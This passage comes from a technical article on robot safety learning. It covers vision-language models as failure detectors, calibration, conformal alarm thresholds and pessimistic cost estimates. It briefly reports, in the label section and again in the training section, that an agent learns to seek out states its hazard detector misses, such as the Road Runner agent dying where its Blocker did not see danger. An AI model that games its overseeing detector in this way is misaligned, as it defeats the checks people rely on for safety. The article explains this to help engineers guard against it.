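| Cosmos v2-8b | 50.6% | 1.2% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
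| Cosmos v3 Super | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |

The best model had an accuracy of 75.8% but missed 43.6% of the failures. Five models detected fewer than one in ten failures because they labeled nearly everything safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected the most failures but also wrongly flagged 64% of the safe images.

The models did worse on image sequences than on single images, even though sequences show movement. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest accuracy on sequences, at 54.7%. About 68% of the sequences contained a failure, so always answering "failure" would have been more accurate.

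Many errors probably come from basic perception. GPT-5.5 correctly identified which object the gripper was holding, if any, 46% of the time, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did so 74% of the time. A flat image also may not show whether an arm that overlaps an object is touching it. A few errors may come from mismatched definitions. The instructions counted an object the robot had moved as a failure even after the robot let go, whereas the ground truth required current contact or a toppled object.

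Extra training might improve a vision-language model's labels. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small vision-language model to recognise when a robot had carried out the wrong instruction. They made failed examples by pairing successful recordings with different instructions, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifted the red one. The trained model was right 90% of the time in simulation and, after a little more training, 74% of the time on real recordings. The failed examples contain no harm, since the robot always moves competently, but a similar method could use a simulator's collision records.

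Odinokov and Yavorskiy's review of earlier research includes similar evidence from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark. Every model broke safety constraints in at least 30% of cases that required it to combine images with physics and the robot's own limits. Models that received extra training on worked examples of safety reasoning did much better.

### Warning before the event

A warning that leaves the robot time to brake is more useful than a label for the current image. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, can give such warnings. The models classified moments in recordings of real robots moving among people and obstacles, indoors and outdoors, as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Each input contained 2 to 32 recent images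 and, in some tests, the robot's speed and its measured distance from obstacles.

The highest accuracy was 73.4%, only slightly better than the 71.6% from always answering "safe". No model in any of the 96 configurations detected more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments, even with the distance measurements.

Part of this failure may come from the ground-truth labels. The researchers labeled most moments by distance, with thresholds for "unsafe" of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6 metres in the three datasets. They withheld these thresholds from the models to avoid giving away the answers. A model that called a person 0.55 metres away "potentially unsafe" could therefore be wrong in one dataset and right in another. The instructions described an unsafe state as contact, extreme proximity or an unavoidable collision, a description that many people would not apply to a slow robot half a metre away.

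The models looked much better when the researchers counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning. Two configurations of InternVL then warned before 84 of 86 unsafe events. A useful warning must also be timely, so the researchers required it to leave enough time to react and brake, plus a safety margin, but to come no more than five seconds before that point.

| Model and input | Useful warning | Too early | Too late | No warning |
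|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 images and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

At most 19 of the 86 events had a useful warning. The figure of 84 is also easy to overrate because it excludes false alarms, so a program that warned constantly would cover all 86 events.

The models' probabilities did not reliably indicate which answers were correct. Qwen2.5-VL gave higher probabilities on average to its correct answers, but InternVL gave clearly higher probabilities to its wrong answers when it received 26 or more images without sensor data. Discarding InternVL's lowest-probability labels in that setting would therefore have removed many of the correct ones.

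These three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL was among the weaker models in Tabbara and colleagues' test. Larger models might give better warnings, although even GPT-5.5 missed nearly half the failures in single images. Newer models may do better than any of these.

### A source of labels or the definition of failure

An engineer could use a vision-language model's failure labels directly as the cost. But with the error rates of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a perfectly safe robot would receive a false cost on 4.8% of its steps, or 48 in an episode of 1,000 steps. That is nearly twice the budget of 25 that many benchmarks use. In addition, 43.6% of real failures would receive no cost. The agent would also have an incentive to seek out the failures that the model misses, like the Road Runner agent that learned to die where its Blocker did not detect it.

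The case for using such models as weak annotators is stronger. Their labels then serve as imperfect evidence for training a separate classifier. If the errors are random, the classifier can average them out. For a state that is a failure with probability $f$, its output would approach

$$0.564 f + 0.048\,(1-f) = 0.048 + 0.516 f$$

A clear failure would score about 0.56 and a clearly safe state about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.31 would separate them well. That threshold doesn't work with Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave every image the same label.

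The errors are probably not random, which weakens this argument. If the model regularly misses contact behind the arm, the classifier will learn that such contact is safe, however many images it is trained on. An engineer can look for such errors by comparing some labels with a simulator's records or with careful human judgements. Tabbara and colleagues consider the models promising as weak annotators but too unreliable to define failure. They trained their safety filter on distances from the simulator instead.

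A model can also write a program that detects failures, as the coding agents in ENPIRE and the language model in PROCO did. An engineer can read such a program, run it on recorded failures and correct a wrong threshold before any robot learns from it. This approach is easier to use for a distance or a force than for something like a frightened face, which may require judging the image directly.

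## How to test a hazard estimate without ground truth

An engineer can find a wrong threshold by reading a detector's code, but can't learn from the code how often the detector goes wrong in the corridor. A real robot has no stored positions to check each output against, and nobody can observe a hazard probability directly, only whether the robot falls. The engineer therefore has to judge the estimate from a small number of outcomes and from other people's judgements, which also contain errors.

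### Misses, false alarms and calibration

A false negative, or miss, is an unsafe state that the estimate classifies as safe. A false positive, or false alarm, is a safe state that it classifies as unsafe. The miss rate is the fraction of unsafe states that it misses, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of safe states that it flags, so an estimate can do well on one and badly on the other.

A hazard estimate is calibrated if its probabilities match how often falls actually happen. If the robot makes 2,000 trips through states with an estimated hazard of 0.05, about 100 of those trips should end in a fall. But if 1% of states lead to a fall, an estimate of 0.01 for every state is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help the robot decide where to drive, because it doesn't distinguish safe states from dangerous ones.

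A proper scoring rule is a score that is best on average when the estimate equals the true probability. One example is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the estimate and $y$ is 1 if a fall followed and 0 if not. With a true hazard of $p$, its average is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. Plain accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. If a state has a hazard of 0.2, a detector is right most often by always calling it safe.

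The logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers is also proper, and it is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. If the true hazard is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, the Brier score is less than 1% worse than for a correct estimate, while the logarithmic loss is 25% worse.

Which errors matter most depends on how the robot uses the estimate. A penalty subtracts a multiple of the estimate from the reward. If every estimate is double the true value, halving the multiple gives the same policy as correct estimates would, so the overall scale hardly matters. Errors in the size of estimates relative to each other matter more, because a single false negative in a rewarding place can lead the robot there.

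A constraint compares the total estimated cost with a budget, so the scale of the estimates matters. If they are half the true values, the policy can incur twice the budgeted cost. But the total can be correct even when many labels are wrong. The best vision-language model in the test by Tabbara and colleagues caught 56.4% of failures and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe images. If a robot is unsafe on 99 steps out of 1,000, a detector with those rates would flag about 56 of the unsafe steps and 43 safe ones. The total would match the true count of 99, although the detector missed 43 unsafe steps.

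An emergency stop depends only on whether the estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose a needless stop has a cost of 1, a fall has a cost of 1,000, and stopping always prevents the fall. The robot should then stop whenever the hazard exceeds 0.001. The estimate has to be accurate around 0.001, which takes thousands of trips to check by the $3/n$ rule, but a very dangerous state can score 0.3 or 0.6 because the robot stops either way. False negatives are the more serious errors, especially in the last moments when braking still works.

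### Why most alarms can be false

The same detector looks much worse when failures are rare. Among 10,000 states of which 1% are unsafe, it would catch 56 of the 100 unsafe states and flag 475 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 56 of its 531 alarms would be right, or about one in ten. In general,

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $h$ is the share of unsafe states that the detector catches, and $f$ is its false-alarm rate.

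| Share of states that are unsafe | Alarms that are right | Unsafe share of states without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 31% |
| 10% | 57% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 11% | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.046% |

The first row matches the test by Tabbara and colleagues, where half the images showed failures. At a base rate of 1%, the absence of an alarm reduces the risk by only about half.

When failures are rare, cutting false alarms makes the detector's alarms more trustworthy than catching more failures does. If 1% of attempts fail, cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 11% to 54%. Catching every failure at the same false-alarm rate would raise it only to 17%. *Guardian* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to detect failed manipulation, correctly classifies 76% to 85% of failures and 91% to 92% of successes. Even with the best of these figures,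 only one alarm in ten would be correct if 1% of attempts failed.

False alarms also add up over a trip. If the robot checks 60 images on a one-minute trip and each safe image has an independent 4.8% chance of a false alarm, 95% of safe trips will include at least one. Successive images look alike, so real errors probably cluster on fewer trips and last longer. So an engineer needs to count errors per trip as well as per image.

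### Setting a threshold from ranks

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the ranking of past examples, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Suppose an engineer has 25 past failures and gives each a score, with lower scores for failures that more closely resemble the others. If the next failure comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking. The chance that it scores no higher than the 21st-lowest past score is therefore at least 21/26, or about 81%. An alarm that goes off for every state with that score or lower misses at most about 19% of future failures on average.

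For $N$ past failures and an acceptable miss rate $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$th-lowest score, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Because $k$ cannot exceed $N$, 25 failures can't support a miss rate below 1/26, or about 4%. A miss rate of one in a thousand takes 999 failures.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, applied this idea to runs that a person had stopped:

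1. A person watches a fixed policy, often in simulation, and stops each run when it becomes unsafe.
2. The software stores the last state of each stopped run.
3. It measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour among the others. The $k$th-smallest of these distances becomes the threshold $r$.
4. While the robot works, an alarm goes off whenever its state is within $r$ of a stored one.

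In an example with four stopped runs, the robot is at 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3 metres along the corridor. The distances to the nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 metres. For a miss rate of 40%, $k = 3$ and $r = 0.3$, so the alarm covers the stretches from 0.7 to 1.8 metres and from 2.0 to 2.6 metres.

Most conformal methods set aside separate failures for choosing the threshold. Feldman and colleagues prove that their method can choose it using the failures already stored for comparison. Adding the new failure to the stored ones could only shorten the distances between neighbours, so a threshold calculated without it is, if anything, too large. Another version of their method subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state and gives fewer false alarms.

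The theorem states that

$$P(\text{next failure falls in the alarm region}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

if the failures are independent draws from one distribution and $\epsilon$ is at least $1/(N+1)$. It works with any measure of distance, provided that nobody tuned the measure on the stored failures. Since each run stops at its first unsafe state, the theorem also limits the share of unsafe runs that pass without any alarm. However, an alarm in the very last state counts as a success, so the theorem doesn't guarantee time to brake. The person can build in some warning by stopping runs early or by marking a state several steps before the failure.

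In simulation, a quadcopter flew towards a goal among obstacles that its controller did not know about, and it collided in 52% of runs. Averaged over 20 repetitions, an alarm based on 25 collisions kept the share of crashes without a warning within the predicted limit. A standard classifier, a random forest with balanced classes, separated safe runs from unsafe ones about as well as the alarm did, so the method's main advantages are that it is simple and can be calibrated from very few failures.

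For the test on real hardware, one researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example because the quadcopter flew too low over a table or through a ladder. The team then built a controller that switched to a backup when its planned path entered the alarm region. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.096, aiming for unsafe behaviour in about 5% of flights ($0.52 \times 0.096$).

The quadcopter made 30 real flights, five on each of six routes. It flew higher over the table and went around the ladder, and its danger score only occasionally exceeded the threshold. These flights show that a person's caution can carry over from simulated video to a real aircraft. They don't measure how much safer the aircraft became, because the original controller flew these routes only in simulation. Even 30 flights without an unsafe moment would rule out only rates of unsafe flights above about 10%.

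### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit on misses holds on average over many possible sets of stored failures, but an engineer has only one set. In the more common version, which uses separate calibration data, 25 failures and a target of 80% typically give a true detection rate about eight percentage points above or below the average.

Unlike the two-sided guarantee of Podolinsky and colleagues, the theorem does not limit false alarms, so an alarm that sounded constantly would satisfy it.

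Future failures also have to resemble past ones. If $\delta$ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, the guaranteed detection rate drops to

$$1 - \epsilon - \frac{N}{N+1}\left(2\delta - \delta^2\right)$$

With 25 failures, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it drops from 90% to 72%. Feldman and colleagues tested this by recording collisions from only one half of a simulated room. The miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started in the other half. It stayed close to its 5% target when a quarter of the recorded flights had started in that half.

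Podolinsky and colleagues saw the same problem with new tasks. Their method's false-alarm rate stayed within the limit in 40% to 86% of the tests that had a threshold, depending on the limit. For two conformal methods that limited only false alarms, the rate stayed within the limit in at most 21%.

### When the policy learns from the estimate

Training a policy to avoid estimated danger changes which failures occur. If the policy learns to stay entirely outside the alarm region, any remaining failures must happen outside it too, so the alarm misses all of them, even if it missed few before training.

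Feldman and colleagues compared several ways of using their 25 simulated collisions, with 50 test runs for each:

| Controller | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| original | 52% |
| switches to actions that a safety critic rates as least risky | 50% |
| must stay out of the alarm region | 32% |
| pays a penalty for entering the alarm region | 30% |
| keeps the original controller until an alarm, then steers to a recorded safe flight | 14% |

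When the controller had to avoid the alarm region, or paid a penalty for entering it, collisions shifted to the corners of the obstacles, where the region had gaps. The last controller probably did better because it left the original policy unchanged until the alarm went off, so the alarm was still applied to the kinds of states it was trained on. The critic's poor result may not hold for critics trained on more than 25 failures.

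An agent also seeks out states whose danger the estimate understates. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between ten familiar turns and one unfamiliar one:

| Action | True hazard | Estimate, each value equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| each of the ten familiar turns | 0.10 | 0.05 or 0.15 |
| the unfamiliar turn | 0.30 | 0.02 or 0.58 |

Every estimate is correct on average. The robot picks the turn with the lowest estimate. Half the time this is the unfamiliar turn at 0.02, and otherwise it is almost always a familiar turn at 0.05. The average estimate for the chosen turn is 0.035, but its average true hazard is 0.20. If the robot picked at random, the average true hazard would be 0.12.

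Training repeats this kind of choice many thousands of times, and any reward in an underestimated state draws the agent back to it. For example, the Road Runner agent died where its Blocker failed to notice the danger. An engineer therefore has to measure errors in the states that the trained policy chooses, because a random sample of states can make the estimate look far better than it is.

### Relabelling, ensembles and added uncertainty

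The most direct remedy is to label new states after every round of training. Once the robot has taken the unfamiliar turn often enough, its estimate moves towards 0.30. Unless the new runs are simulated, the robot has to take the risk before its estimate can be corrected. Failures also become rarer as the policy improves, just as takeovers do, so there are fewer new ones to learn from.

Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different starting points or samples of the data. Their estimates tend to be close together for familiar states and spread out for unfamiliar ones. Five networks might estimate the hazard of the unfamiliar turn at 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.63. A robot that used only the first estimate would take the turn, while one that used the highest would not.

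*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies this to predictions of how the robot moves, by requiring a policy to stay within its safety budget under every sampled model. In a test on a real remote-controlled race car, a version that checked only its critics' average had higher safety costs during training than one that checked the whole ensemble. But an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If nobody labeled collisions with glass doors, all five networks will predict that driving into one is safe.

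The estimate can also include its own uncertainty. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace an unknown cost with

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = \mu_c(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_c(s,a)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the estimated cost, $\sigma_c$ is its uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. In the example, let the added term be 0.05 for a familiar turn and 0.28 for the unfamiliar one. The familiar turns then score 0.10 or 0.20 and the unfamiliar one scores 0.30 or 0.86. The robot picks a familiar turn with a score of 0.10, which is also its true hazard.

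Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious backup policy from a simulator or recorded data. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the backup:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\tilde{c}(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about how the robot will move, and $\lambda$ is its weight. If the total reaches the budget, the backup takes over for the rest of the episode. The learning policy is trained in a learned model where the episode ends at that point and the policy receives the reward the backup is expected to get. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup whenever it can get more reward on its own.

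The main proof assumes that the cost function is known, but Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to unknown costs in an appendix. If the true cost is within $\beta\sigma_c$ of the estimate, it cannot exceed $\tilde{c}$, so using $\tilde{c}$ cannot understate the total. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within budget in every training episode. This result also requires smooth costs and dynamics, random disturbances of a known kind, and a backup policy that meets the budget under every plausible model.

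On a real race car that had to drive around tyres, SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training in five repetitions and ended with roughly twice the backup policy's reward. The cost came from the car's tracked position and kinetic energy, so this experiment didn't test labels from people. Such labels can be wrong, and $\sigma_c$ cannot detect those errors because it measures a lack of data.

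### Exploring outwards from a safe start

Gaussian-process safe exploration extends the same caution to places the robot has never been. It uses a Gaussian process's estimate of the failure margin at each point, $\mu$, and the uncertainty of that estimate, $\sigma$. The robot may try a point only when

$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) > 0$$

The robot needs at least one safe starting point, and the margin must change smoothly enough that a measurement at one point helps estimate the margin at nearby points.

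As a simplified example without measurement noise, suppose the robot has to find out how fast it can turn without tipping its load. At 0.5 metres per second it measures a margin of 0.6. The margin can fall by at most 1 for every extra metre per second, so all speeds below 1.1 metres per second must be safe. The robot tries 1.0, measures a margin of 0.3, and can now go up to 1.3. It approaches the limit in smaller and smaller steps without crossing it.

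If a loose box slides suddenly at 0.9 metres per second, the smoothness assumption is false and the first trial may tip the load. A 0/1 cost also violates the assumption, because it stays at 0 until the failure. The method therefore suits hazards with a measurable margin better than outcomes that people can only label as safe or unsafe.

Early work of this kind handled only a few variables. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* models the robot's movements with a Gaussian process and takes the cost function as given. It assumes a starting policy that stays within budget by some margin under every plausible model, and a known limit on how irregular the true dynamics can be. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method respected the safety limit in every episode, while a version that relied on the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks.

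This caution can reduce reward. The guarantee of near-optimal reward in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers only policies that the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones, so the agent may never discover a better route on the far side of a dangerous region. In one of Wendl and colleagues' simulated tasks, reducing the weight on uncertainty gave higher rewards, while increasing it made the agent keep to the limit more reliably and lowered rewards only modestly. The loss could be larger in their race car task, where a car that always used the backup would earn about half as much as the trained policy.

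A pessimistic estimate can also keep the agent from collecting the evidence that would lower it. Suppose a shortcut has a 1% chance of a fall, the limit is 2%, and the robot adds two standard errors to its estimate. The robot would need about 400 trips on the shortcut to bring the adjusted estimate below 2%, and would fall about four times during those trips. If the rule forbids the shortcut until then, the evidence has to come from a simulator, from similar floors, or from trips with a person ready to catch the robot.

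### What to compare the estimate with

A real-world test needs some reference for what was dangerous, and each available reference has its own bias.

| Reference | Best use | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| near misses | checking whether the estimate rises before trouble in ordinary work | their number can fall without accidents falling |
| independent annotators | harms that no sensor records | annotators share blind spots and differ in caution |
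| staged failures | measuring the miss rate and warning time | they include only failures that somebody thought of |

**Near misses** are useful because they happen more often than accidents. If one in 50 near misses on the stairs would end in a fall, then 200 near misses in 10,000 trips imply four falls. But this ratio can change with the policy. A new policy might have only 40 near misses, which would imply 0.8 falls at the old ratio. If it drives so fast that one in five becomes a fall, the actual number is eight. The problem gets worse if the training penalises near misses, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever counts as one. Near misses should also be recorded with a different sensor from the one used for the hazard estimate, because a camera that overlooks people in dark clothing would miss both the danger and the near miss.

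Independent annotators should see neither the hazard estimate nor how the run ended, because knowing that a robot fell makes the moments before look more dangerous. Comparing two annotators' marks also gives an estimate of how many unsafe moments both missed. Suppose one marks 40 moments, the other marks 50, and 32 are the same. If they work independently, the total is about $40 \times 50 / 32$, or 62, compared with the 58 they found together. If both tend to overlook the same things, the true total is higher.

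Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate alarm region from each of two annotators' labels and checking how well each region covers the other annotator's labels. If coverage is poor, the annotators probably have different standards, and an alarm that combines both regions can respect both standards. In their own experiments with human labels, one of the researchers provided the labels, so they tested agreement with a single person's idea of safety. Podolinsky and colleagues used the same vision-language model to produce the failure times for both training and testing, so their results would not reveal a consistent error by that model.

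**Staged failures** have a known time and cause. An engineer can roll a padded dummy into the robot's path, or use a tether to catch the robot at the top of the stairs. If none of about 60 staged failures is missed, the $3/n$ rule puts the miss rate for such failures below 5%. Staged failures can't be used to estimate how common failures are. Nearly nine in ten of the runs that Tabbara and colleagues staged included a violation, so the share of alarms that are correct would be much higher in such data than in normal operation.

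The engineer also needs ordinary trips to measure false alarms and the base rate. In principle, the base rate follows from the share of states with an alarm, $a$:

$$b = \frac{a - f}{h - f}$$

If the earlier detector raises alarms on 5.3% of states, this gives a base rate of about 1%. But if the true false-alarm rate is 5.3% instead of 4.8%, the same alarms could come from a robot that is never unsafe. Estimating how often a rare hazard occurs therefore requires knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely.

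During these trips, the software should record its alarms without acting on them, while a person or a separate system keeps the robot safe. If the software stopped the robot after an alarm, no one could see what would have happened without the stop, and a takeover causes the same problem.
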